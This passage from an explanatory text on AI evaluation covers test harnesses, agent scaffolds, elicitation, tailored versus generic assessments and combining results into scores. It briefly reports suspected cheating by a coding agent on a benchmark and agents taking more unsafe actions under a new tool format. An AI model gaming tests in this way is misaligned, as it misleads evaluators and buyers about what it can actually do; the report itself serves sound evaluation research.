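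*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) addresses similar problems with a platform for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Hospitals and banks often can't let data leave their control, so the assessment software has to be able to run where the data are. Access also has to differ by role. The provider may not read the authority's internal deliberations, the authority may have no right to proprietary details of the model, and testers may have no reason to see legal risk assessments. The platform keeps the evidence in one repository and generates reports from it for the provider, the authority and affected communities.

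An evaluator who doesn't need all this can use a general harness. The two best-known public examples are Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver that sets how the system works through each item, and a scorer. Moonshot has connectors to models and "recipes" that combine datasets with metrics. Both come with many public benchmarks. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators who use such harnesses don't have to write their own code to send queries, handle errors and keep logs, which reduces the risk of mistakes.

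A successful connection doesn't guarantee that the system is working normally. A provider may serve a compressed version of a model, or an evaluator who runs a model on their own machines may put the prompts in the wrong format. The scores then fall without any error message. The network suggests running a few items first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This will catch large faults, but smaller ones may go unnoticed because developers disclose few of their settings.

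### Why agents are harder to connect

Evaluating a chatbot takes little more than a prompt, but evaluating an agent also requires tools, files and rules about when to stop. Most agent benchmarks supply these through their own scaffold, so an agent's scores on two benchmarks may differ because of the scaffolds as well as the tasks.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces those scaffolds with a single shared one. It describes each benchmark as a set of instructions, a set of tools and a set of environments. The instructions contain the tasks, along with scoring information that the agent doesn't see. The tools are functions with a standard description of their inputs and outputs. The environments are the databases, files or services that the tools act on. Every task gets its own copy, so one task can't affect the next.

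The benchmark's original success criteria still apply. When a task changes a database, the framework replays the reference actions from the same starting point and checks whether the agent's final database matches the result. If the task also requires a correct answer, the agent must get both right. For example, an agent that told a customer the correct refund amount but never recorded the refund would fail.

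Zhu and colleagues ran 15 models on seven benchmarks, though not in every combination, for a total of more than 400,000 attempts. They found large changes in both directions from the benchmarks' originally reported scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on a set of database tasks, apparently because the new tool format prevented many formatting errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell by 11 to 36 points on three sets of customer service tasks.

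Some rankings also changed. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.0%, but under the shared scaffold GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.7%. GPT-4o is newer and generally more capable, so the most likely explanation is that the shared scaffold suited it badly. Zhu and colleagues noticed that its longer replies sometimes delayed a tool call or broke the expected format. The provider may also have updated a model after the original scores were recorded.

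Safety scores also changed. On Agent-SafetyBench, which measures how often an agent behaves safely, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 31.2% to 21.0% and Qwen2.5-72B from 37.3% to 22.9%. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suggest that the new tool format let the agents complete more actions, including unsafe ones that formatting errors had previously stopped. If so, the old format had made the agents look safer than they were.

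The environment can affect scores as much as the scaffold does. For tasks that require web searches, the framework can replace the live web with saved pages. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 24.5% of one set of questions correctly on the live web and 59.0% with the saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked automated visitors, but the researchers also built the saved collection from the benchmark's reference sources, which probably made the answers easier to find.

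*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduces General AgentBench, a benchmark of 496 tasks drawn from seven existing datasets on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. The benchmark makes all the tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to find and call tools. Each dataset's environment becomes a server, and a central host lists every server's tools and passes each call to the right one. An agent with a coding task therefore also sees the tools for searching the web and serving customers.

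The researchers tested ten models three times in each of two settings, one with only the tools for each kind of task and one with the full set. Every model's average score was lower with the full set, by between 7.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 31.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of its score with the specialised tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 3.5 points with the specialised tools but trailed it by 4.6 points with the full set. Some scores on individual tests rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, which went from 16.2% to 23.1%. The researchers attribute such gains to agents finding uses for tools from other kinds of task.

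The common interface changed what the evaluation measured. With specialised tools, a coding task tests whether an agent can write code, but with the full set of tools it also tests whether the agent can pick the right ones from a long list. The second version is closer to the work of a general assistant, but a firm buying a coding agent with a handful of tools would learn more from the first.

The cost of adding a system or benchmark depends on how much the framework standardises.

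| Framework | What the researchers ran | To add a model | To add a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor Adapters, from Shi and colleagues | 8 models, 54 benchmarks | Connect its agent to the framework once | Rewrite the tasks, rebuild the environment, compare with the original and pass review |
| *AgentCompass* | 7 models, 8 benchmarks | Specify its address, settings and message format | Write and register one software component |
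| UniACE, from Zhu and colleagues | 15 models, 7 benchmarks | Edit a configuration file | Convert it into instructions, tools and environments |
| General AgentBench, from Li and colleagues | 10 models, 7 datasets | Connect it to the central host and check that it can handle the longest inputs | Turn its environment into a server |

Adding a model takes little work in all four if it can already call tools in a standard way, but running it may be expensive. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing for their main study. They later selected 82 difficult tasks, which cost between $4 and $293 per run depending on the model and scaffold. They also found that many of the 54 benchmarks were redundant for ranking models, since each benchmark outside a chosen set of 12 ranked the systems much like at least one benchmark in that set.

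### The same conditions for all, or the best for each?

Scoring should be the same for every system. If a strict judge grades one agent's work and a lenient judge grades another's, their scores can't be compared. It is harder to decide whether every system should also get the same prompts, tools and scaffold.

Testing every model with the same scaffold can lower some models' scores. On the 82 difficult tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, but 19.5% with Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that Shi and colleagues used for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 20.7% with Anthropic's Claude Code to 15.9% with Terminus-2. Part of the drop comes from missing tools, because Terminus-2 gives an agent only a command line, without built-in tools for images or the web. GLM 5.2, a model from another company, solved one more task with Terminus-2 than with Claude Code.

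These figures come from one run each. AgentCompass averaged three runs, and its results show how far a common scaffold can favour one system. On a multilingual test of fixing software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28 points when both used a scaffold called Mini-SWE-agent, but Gemini led by one point when both used the OpenHands scaffold. Both comparisons gave the two models identical conditions, yet a buyer who saw only the first would have badly misjudged the difference between them.

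Shi and colleagues conclude from their larger study that the model matters more than the scaffold. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst models, and 9 points between scaffolds. However, their eight models ranged from the very small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and few buyers would find it hard to choose between those two. A 9-point difference from the scaffold could easily decide the ranking of models that are closer in performance.

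The right test conditions depend on how someone will use the result. A company that buys a finished agent gets the scaffold with it, so the evaluator should test the product as sold. A developer putting a new model into an existing product should keep that product's scaffold fixed. If a regulator asks whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a low score from an unsuitable prompt would be falsely reassuring, so the evaluator should look for the conditions that bring out the model's full ability.

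Zhu and colleagues argue that evaluators should report an agent's score as a property of the whole configuration, and they don't claim that their shared scaffold is neutral. An evaluator with enough money can also publish two scores for each system, one under common conditions and one after tuning. A buyer could conclude from a large gap that the system needs careful setup.

### How to tune without spoiling the test

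Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a system shows the performance the evaluation is meant to measure. An example from Zhu and colleagues' study shows why it may be necessary. One question required several searches to find the current headmistress of the school that a football coach had attended. With the benchmark's original scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped after three of its 20 permitted steps and replied "I do not know", the exact fallback wording given in the prompt.

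With the new scaffold, the same model used the same search tools and found the right answer in five steps. The new scaffold's prompt was about 120 lines long and included a worked example with several searches. The scaffolds also differed in how they stored earlier results and handled errors, so it isn't clear which change helped. But the first result clearly understated what the model could do.

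An evaluator may tune a system to the test itself. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 items right, whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on those items and reports the best score. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the highest of the 20 will on average be about 59%, but the winning prompt would score only about 50% on new items. An equally able system tested with only one prompt would appear about 9 points worse.

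The international network therefore recommends dividing the items into three separate sets:

- **Exploratory set:** two to five items, which the evaluator reads closely to see how the system behaves.
- **Tuning set:** 70–80% of the items, for trying out prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** 20–30% of the items, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over and uses only for the final score.

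The employer could use 5 pairs of CVs to see how the chatbot replies, 370 to find a prompt that makes it return complete lists, and 125 for the evaluation itself. Pairs made from the same CV should go into the same set, or the evaluation set will contain near-copies of pairs the employer has already used to tune the prompt.

If the employer changes the prompt because it dislikes the final score, those 125 pairs have become tuning data and the employer needs new ones. The network calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

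The split makes the final score less precise. With 125 pairs instead of 500, the margin of error is twice as wide. The network offers its percentages only as a rule of thumb, because the number of items in each set is what matters. For example, an evaluator with 10,000 items would not need 7,000 for tuning.

A fair comparison also requires similar effort in tuning each system. A vendor's engineers may spend weeks tuning their own product and only an afternoon on a competitor's. The evaluator can reduce this imbalance by allowing the same number of tuning attempts or hours for every system and publishing that limit.

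Tuning for the best result is also wrong for some properties. If the employer searched for the prompt that produced the smallest gap between men and women, it would learn how fair the chatbot can be, but recruiters might use a different prompt with applicants. To test ordinary behaviour, the evaluator should tune the system only enough to make it work as it would in practice.

### What the interface hides

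Nearly every language model accepts and returns text, so an evaluation that only sends text and reads the replies will run on almost any of them. This kind of access, called black-box, works well for the name test, which requires only CVs and ranks, but it limits what an evaluator can find out.

Testing a system only through its inputs and outputs gives little information about causes. If a system that ranks job applicants places a woman lower after the employer adds a two-year gap to her CV, the model may have learned to penalise gaps, a separate filter may have removed her, or the software that reads the file may have misread the dates. Each fault needs a different remedy, but all three could produce the same rank.

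A final answer also doesn't show how an agent reached it. GLM-5.2 had the highest scores of the seven models that AgentCompass tested on SWE-bench Pro, a demanding set of programming tasks. But when the researchers checked successful attempts on this benchmark and a similar one, they suspected cheating in 39% of GLM-5.2's and fewer than 1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. They counted any suspicious action, whether or not it had led to the success, so the share of successes that depended on cheating may be lower. An evaluator who received only the finished code would have had no reason to check for cheating.

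Safeguards are hard to test for the same reason. When a system declines a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter the provider has added. A business that later runs the same model without the filter could get a very different result. The network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, but an outsider may have to rely on what the provider tells them.

One compromise is to evaluate agents from their transcripts, also known as execution traces. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a framework that scores agents on qualities including security and behaviour, using only their traces. The framework therefore doesn't depend on which model or scaffold produced the traces, and evaluators can apply a new scoring method to old traces without rerunning the agent. But the vendor has to provide the traces, and the score can't reflect steps that the vendor's software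 didn't record.

The more an evaluation requires of a system's interface, the fewer systems it can be run on. An evaluator can run a basic test that needs only inputs and outputs on every system, and add further tests for those that provide traces or let the evaluator switch safeguards off. The report should mark missing results as "not tested". If it averaged only the available results, a vendor could improve its product's score by withholding traces.

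## When does a generic evaluation miss what matters about a particular system?

The employer can now run its name test on any system that ranks CVs, but a test that is easy to move to a new use can still miss the main risks of that use. A bank that uses a similar system to rank loan applications could adapt the test in an afternoon by writing 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The adapted test would not check how the system uses an applicant's postcode, which may reveal her ethnicity even if the system ignores her name. It also would not check how the system treats a recent gap in employment, which may have little bearing on how well she would do a job but has some bearing on whether she can repay a loan.

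### Why one method cannot measure everything

NIST, the US standards agency, has evaluated thousands of AI systems since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. In *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft for a workshop, its planning team wrote that it did not believe anyone could develop a single meaningful method for measuring all of AI. AI has many applications, each may run in many settings, and an evaluator may want to measure several properties in each. The team added that even with great effort NIST could not address every application and setting individually, so it would concentrate on those where people most needed measurements.

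Trustworthiness is especially hard to standardise. NIST describes it as contextual, because the importance of each component and the right way to measure it can change with the setting. Privacy matters a great deal in a system that reads medical records, but hardly at all in one that sorts potatoes by size.

Even a correct score can mean different things depending on where a system is used. Suppose a classifier that looks for tumours in scans finds 90% of the tumours (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy scans (its specificity). A screening programme uses it on the general population, and a specialist clinic uses it on patients whose doctors already suspect cancer.

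| | Screening programme | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scanned | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with a tumour | 60 | 3,000 |
| Tumours found | 54 | 2,700 |
| Tumours missed | 6 | 300 |
| False alarms | 994 | 700 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5% | 79% |

In the screening programme, about 19 out of 20 patients with an alarm are healthy, and someone has to examine them all. The clinic has fewer false alarms but misses 300 tumours. The developer could lower the classifier's cut-off, which would find more tumours but raise more false alarms, or raise it to do the opposite, and the two users might well want different settings. A rule that required 90% on both measures would pass the classifier in both places, but neither user could learn from the pass whether it had the right setting.

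The harm also depends on who uses the system. An experienced radiologist may dismiss in seconds a false alarm that would lead a junior doctor to order a biopsy.

### A harm that general benchmarks overlook

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, tried out NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks by having several language models recommend houses to potential buyers. It looked for racial bias and for steering, which means guiding buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race.

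NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by eighteen organisations, concludes that evaluators make the most consequential decisions at the start, when they define what to measure and why. If nobody considers civil rights at that point, even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms.

Steering is easy to miss because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. If a model sends two families with the same budget and needs to different districts, every house on both lists may be a good match. A general bias benchmark that tests for insults and stereotypes would miss the steering. The signatories attribute this gap to the field having yet to turn concerns such as steering into testable criteria, rather than to the design of any particular benchmark.

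The signatories want evaluations in fields such as housing, lending and employment to cover both disparate treatment, where a system gives different outputs for identical inputs because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, where outcomes are worse for a protected group. The employer's name test covers only disparate treatment, while a test of career breaks would look for disparate impact. They also want legal and compliance staff to help design evaluations, since engineers may not know which comparisons matter legally.

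The letter contains no scores, so readers can't tell how strongly the models steered buyers. But the argument about what existing benchmarks cover doesn't depend on the size of the effect. NFHA also found a more practical reason to involve people, because manual checks of the raw data revealed invented content and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

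A general benchmark may also be a poor measure of what it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of this problem. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those clearly off topic. A team of 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and answered a set of questions about each.

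Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks | Why a buyer should care |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the property it measures | 78.2%, but experts dispute nearly half of these definitions | The buyer may mean something else by "safety" |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | Success on artificial tasks may not carry over to the job |
| Takes all its items from data that happened to be available | 12.3% | The items may not resemble the buyer's cases |
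| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | Without this, nobody knows how well the score predicts real use |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | A small lead may be luck |
| Offers evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% | For the rest, the buyer has to take the label on trust |

One of their examples shows how convenient data can mislead. Students sit the AIME, an American mathematics exam, without calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses these questions will not predict how well a model handles large numbers, a weakness of language models. An accountancy firm that chose the model with the best mathematics score could therefore get one that makes mistakes with its clients' figures.

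The percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed only 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, where field-specific tests are perhaps more likely to appear.

Bean and colleagues recommend building better benchmarks, for example by stating what a definition excludes and drawing items at random from a defined range of tasks. Their findings are a good reason for a hospital not to rely on a general "reasoning" score, but they do not show that the hospital's own test would be better. A test that three busy employees wrote in a week could easily have an unclear definition, data chosen for convenience and no statistical analysis.

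### What a common test does better

A widely used test attracts scrutiny that a private one doesn't get. Outsiders found errors in half of τ-bench's airline tasks because they could inspect the tasks and the agents' transcripts. If a hospital makes the same kind of mistake in the answer key for its own private test, the error may go unnoticed for as long as the test is in use.

Common tests are also cheaper. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points to ready-made code libraries, many open source, that check properties such as fairness and robustness. It argues that these tools should be standardised because people will more readily accept assessments that use consistent methods.

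The most important advantage of a fixed test may be that it makes it harder for vendors to choose a flattering one. A vendor that designs its own evaluation can test thoroughly whether applicants' names affect how its CV ranker scores them, and never mention that the ranker penalises career breaks.

NIST's guidance on risk management suggests a partial remedy. According to *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, NIST recommends that organisations record how they chose their metrics, including those they considered and didn't use, and list the risks they identified but will not measure, with reasons. This would make it harder for the vendor to leave out career breaks without saying so, although it could still claim never to have thought of them. The record is most useful if the vendor has to submit it before running any tests.

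Vendors can prepare for a fixed test. If every buyer used the same 500 pairs of CVs, vendors would soon make sure their products passed, whether or not those products treated other applicants fairly.

Much of the conflict between generic and specific evaluation goes away if evaluators design a test for a use instead of a product. A hospital choosing between four tumour classifiers needs a test that suits its own patients, and it can run that test on all four. It doesn't need to compare them with systems built for other uses, such as an airline's chatbot.

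This works less well for a developer whose model has thousands of uses, so the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems. The forum is an industry-supported non-profit that draws on its member firms' expertise, so it has a stake in what such guidance requires. The civil rights groups also wanted more specific guidance, but for each sector. A general-purpose model that recommends houses would need both kinds, because housing experts may not know how a change of prompt affects the model and its developer may not know what steering means in housing.

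### Ways to combine common and specific parts

Most proposals keep some part of the evaluation the same for every system and leave the rest open, but they differ in which part.

| Approach | The same for every system | Decided for each system |
|---|---|---|
| Common procedure | The stages of planning, testing and interpreting | The tests |
| Catalogue narrowed by risk | A list of dimensions and possible checks | Which dimensions carry enough risk to examine |
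| Stated operating domain | The rule that every claim has explicit limits | The limits |
| Common core with add-ons | A set of dimensions that everyone covers | Extra tests for a sector or use |
| Depth in proportion to risk | The topics to consider | How much evidence each topic needs |

The TEVV-Athlon framework, which NIST published as a draft in August 2026, specifies only how to build an assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation first states its objectives ("articulate and organize"), then decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the tests ("apply and measure"), and finally interprets the results ("synthesize and interrogate").

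The resulting assessment, a TEVV-Athlon, consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the CV ranker, one event might be the name test and another a session in which recruiters work with the rankings. Both could supply data on a block about fairness.

NIST wants the framework to suit everything from simple statistical models to agents, so it leaves the hardest decisions to the user. Two employers could follow all four stages and have no tests in common. The review of 445 benchmarks found that many experts struggle to define what they are measuring, and a small company is unlikely to find it easier. The draft includes a worked example, but only trials by other organisations will show whether they can produce good assessments with the framework.

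NIST also runs an online Metrology Center that collects metrics, methods and tools, and it encourages organisations to pick those that fit their use. NIST does not endorse the entries or judge their suitability, so a buyer without expertise gets a long list and little help in choosing from it.

*A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber et al., 2023) describes a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for choosing what to evaluate based on a system's risks. The evaluator estimates the risk in six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. The evaluator drops the low-risk dimensions, then sets objectives for the others and judges whether the measures taken are enough to meet them. Finally, the evaluator considers all the dimensions together, because improving one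 can worsen another. For example, deleting applicants' personal details protects their privacy but makes it harder to check whether women do worse than men.

Because the evaluator estimates the risks before running the tests, a wrong estimate can leave a problem untested. An employer that removes names from CVs might sincerely rate the risk of unfairness as low, skip the fairness tests and never discover that its system penalises applicants for career breaks. Someone other than the employer should therefore review every "low" rating.

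Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) proposes that developers of other high-risk AI do the same. They would also specify what the system must be able to do within its domain, restrict its use accordingly and estimate the remaining risks.

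Stating the domain might change "finds 90% of tumours" to "finds 90% of tumours in scans of adults from these two models of scanner". A hospital that uses a third model then knows the result does not cover its scans. But a vendor can define the domain so narrowly that the score is excellent and few hospitals fall inside it.

Such a boundary is harder to draw around a chatbot, because customers can type anything. Stettinger and colleagues expect most AI systems to operate in complex, unpredictable surroundings and call for new ways to describe the limits. A boundary is also useful only if something happens when the system crosses it. The evaluator should give the classifier a scan from the wrong scanner and check whether it raises a warning or reports a healthy patient with high confidence.

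*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common core, with add-ons, for evaluating language models, agents, and systems that combine text with images or sound. Every evaluation covers the same eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. If a dimension has no suitable test for a type of system, the evaluator marks it "not applicable" so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a failure.

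The tests within each dimension depend on the type of system. Evaluators judge a language model by its outputs, an agent by its whole sequence of actions, and a multimodal system by how well it relates, say, a picture to a caption. They can also add tests for a particular use, such as whether a personal-care agent hands over to a human when its user is in distress, or whether a teaching agent sticks to the evidence when a student wants it to agree with a mistake.

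Raza and colleagues convert all the results to a common scale from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), which again raises the problem of using one threshold for every system. A score of 80% or more on measures such as accuracy counts as excellent. In the screening programme, a classifier that labelled every scan healthy would be 99.4% accurate and find no tumours. The F1 score, which is also on their list, would reveal this failure, but only if the evaluator used it too. Few doctors would call a classifier excellent if it found 80% of the tumours, because it would miss 12 of the 60 patients who had one.

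The same is true of the framework's safety limit for agents, which flags an agent as unsuitable for deployment if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. An agent that broke a safety rule in 15% of its actions would not be flagged, although hardly any retailer would want it handling customers' money. The researchers describe their thresholds as defaults that can change between versions of the protocol, and they acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in real settings. A hospital would need to set its own thresholds long before that testing.

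The same framework also requires more evidence about safety and governance when a system is more capable or its use is riskier. An evaluator might spend a day on a program that suggests recipes and several months on one that advises on drug doses.

Someone still has to decide how risky the use is. The civil rights groups would decide by sector, with higher standards for any system used in a field such as housing, lending or healthcare. These standards could include separate results for each protected group, documented human oversight and monitoring after release. A sector rule is cruder than estimating each system's risk, since a hospital's canteen menu planner would face the same standards as its tumour classifier unless the rule made an exception. But it gives vendors less opportunity to argue that their own systems are less risky.

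### One catalogue, two systems

The Fraunhofer catalogue, with Brunner and colleagues' additions, is detailed enough to try on two very different hypothetical systems. The first is a classifier that marks possible tumours in a hospital's screening scans, where a radiologist still reads every scan. The second is a retailer's agent that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds of up to £100 without approval.

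Both evaluations start by defining the application and identifying the people it affects, then rate the risk in the same six dimensions, set objectives and look for evidence. The evaluators can use the same forms, keep the same kinds of records and calculate margins of error in the same way, but almost everything they put into this structure has to differ between the two evaluations.

The dimension of autonomy and control is an example. Brunner and colleagues sort systems into four categories, from those that only assist people to those that act alone even when something goes wrong. The hospital's classifier only assists, so the hospital might rate the risk as low and drop the dimension. A radiologist who knows the department could object that someone with a hundred scans to read before lunch may start to skim those the classifier hasn't marked. The hospital would then have to test the classifier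 both alone and with radiologists using it. The retailer's agent acts by itself, but staff monitor it and can step in, so its evaluator needs to know how quickly staff can stop a run of wrong refunds.

| What each evaluation needs | Tumour classifier | Customer-service agent | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Scans from the hospital's own machines and patients | Realistic complaints, unclear requests and attempted fraud | Radiologists; support staff |
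| Correct answers | Biopsy results, or later check-ups for patients who had no biopsy | The refund policy and the order database | Pathologists; the managers who set the policy |
| The most serious errors | Missed tumours | Wrong refunds, or disclosure of another customer's details | Doctors and patients; finance and legal staff |
| A definition of fairness | The same share of tumours found in every group of patients | The same outcome for the same complaint, however fluently the customer writes | Clinicians and patient groups; lawyers and customers |
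| Operating limits | Scanner models, patients' ages, image quality | Countries, languages, types of order | Imaging specialists; product managers |
| Reasons to test again | A new scanner or a different mix of patients | A new refund policy or an update to the model | Equipment managers; software engineers |

Some tools suit one system but not the other. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that tests neural networks by attacking them, could help the hospital find out whether small changes to a scan make the classifier miss a tumour. The retailer needs people to write messages that try to trick the agent into paying out. It also has to repeat each test several times, whereas the hospital would learn little from repetition, because a typical image classifier gives the same answer every time it gets the same scan.

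The cost of good evidence differs even more. Suppose both organisations expect a success rate of about 90% and want to know it to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. They need the same number of cases:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385.

The retailer needs 385 separate conversations, which it could collect in a day. The hospital wants to know the share of tumours found, so it needs 385 tumours, or about 64,000 scans if 6 in every 1,000 people screened have one. To measure the rate with the same precision in each of four patient groups, it needs 385 tumours from each.

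The hospital can save work by collecting scans with known tumours from its archive or from other hospitals. It must then calculate the expected number of false alarms using the real tumour rate of 6 in 1,000, because tumours will be far more common in the test than among its patients. Scans from other hospitals may also come from different machines, so the result may still not apply to this hospital.

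A second hospital with similar scanners and patients could reuse nearly all of this work, while a second retailer could reuse the complaints but would have to rewrite the correct answers to match its own refund policy. Tailoring is therefore most affordable when organisations that use a system for the same purpose share the cost, for example through a professional body or a regulator.

### Can anyone compare tailored evaluations?

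If the hospital and the retailer both report that their systems are "sufficiently reliable", a regulator can't tell whether they mean the same thing. The same problem arises with two hospitals if each has written its own test.

Evaluators can still describe different tests in the same terms, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) offers a structure for doing so. The regulator could then compare the two hospitals' evaluations, see that one used 385 tumours and the other 40, and give more weight to the first result. But if the hospitals tested different classifiers on different patients, nobody can tell from their reports which classifier is better.

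*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) takes standardisation further by having assessors match each project's evidence, which outsiders can inspect, to a common list of security controls. Software then applies fixed rules for each type of attack in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Under the same policy settings, the results are repeatable and comparable across projects.

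The researchers tried this on five open-source projects. When they added new evidence of a control to a copy of a project, the assessment changed because of that evidence alone. Five projects are a small sample, and evidence that a control exists does not show how well it works in a particular hospital or shop. Security is also a favourable case, because many attacks work similarly on different products. There is no similar list of the ways a system can be unfair, and the housing example suggests that people in each sector would have to write their own.

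### When flexibility turns into a checklist

Drawing on a long career assessing technology risks, Larry Marks (2026) writes in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He expects pressure to standardise NIST's new framework, TEVV-Athlon, as well, because auditors want evidence, executives want results they can understand, and regulators want to see that controls exist. These demands are reasonable, but together they can turn a flexible framework's open questions into a checklist.

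Marks thinks the framework's flexibility is part of its value and that compliance departments should resist removing it. Before relying on any result, he would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. He would ask the same questions of a vendor with impressive benchmark scores, because those scores may have little to do with how the buyer plans to use the product.

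This is one consultant's opinion, and people could treat his four questions as boxes to tick too. An employee in a hurry can answer "What didn't we test?" with "nothing significant". The answer is harder to fake if it has consequences. For example, if the hospital has to name the scanners it didn't test, and may not use the classifier with them until it has, the radiologists who work with those scanners will soon notice a careless answer.

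## Can the results be reduced to one score or label?

A thorough evaluation might give the employer a measure of the gap in rank between men and women, a failure rate on altered CVs, an estimate of privacy risk and notes from interviews with recruiters. A manager choosing between three products may not have time to read all this, and an applicant may not understand it. Ahuja and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a score or badge could summarise such results. People without technical training could read it, and buyers could use it to compare products.

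To produce a single score, evaluators have to convert every result to a common scale and decide how much each property counts. They also have to accept that strength in one property can make up for weakness in another, so an unfair system can raise its score by being secure.

### How weights and scales pick the winner

Suppose evaluators score two CV rankers from 0 to 1 on fairness, robustness and privacy. System A gets 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, and system B gets 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, in which the evaluators multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The weights add up to 1.

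| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| Fairness counts double (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.675 | A |
| Robustness counts double (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.65 | 0.725 | B |
| Only the worst property counts | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |

If system A scores 0.3 higher than system B on fairness and 0.3 lower on robustness, A wins any weighted sum that gives fairness even slightly more weight than robustness. Someone who wanted A to win could adjust the weights without changing the tests. Raza and colleagues therefore require evaluators who calculate a total to declare and justify their weights before scoring.

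The scale matters too. Suppose the evaluators decide that a robustness of 0.5 is useless and should count as 0, and stretch the rest of the scale to fit. A's robustness falls to 0 and B's to 0.6. With equal weights, B now leads by 0.63 to 0.53, although neither system has changed.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) uses published results for eight language models, all now several years old, to show how weights affect their ranking. When robustness got 60% of the weight, GPT-4 came first with 71.9 out of 100 and Llama 2 came third. When avoiding toxic language got the most weight, Llama 2 came first with 75.8 and GPT-4 fell to third with 63.6.

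Steinle's remedy is to draw thousands of sets of weights at random and report how often each model wins. A user who cares most about privacy can make high privacy weights more likely in the draw. But a model that is always a close second scores 0%. In another set of results, for 21 models, ERNIE came second by simple averaging but scored 0.0% by this method, while Open Assistant came 17th by averaging and scored 9.8%.

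Weights matter less when systems differ a great deal. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 language models on safety, security and privacy, then ranked them again under 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within a tier depended on the weights. This is a good argument for a label with a few broad grades instead of an exact ranking.

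Even a stable grade can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5 came top overall in that study and scored 3.8 points higher than its predecessor, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. Changing the weights can't fully solve this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that, for any weighted sum that gives some weight to every property, one system can have a higher total than another and still do worse on the property that matters most. For example, if three properties count equally, a system that scores 1, 1 and 0 gets 0.67 and beats one that scores 0.6 on all three.

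### The FRIES Trust Score

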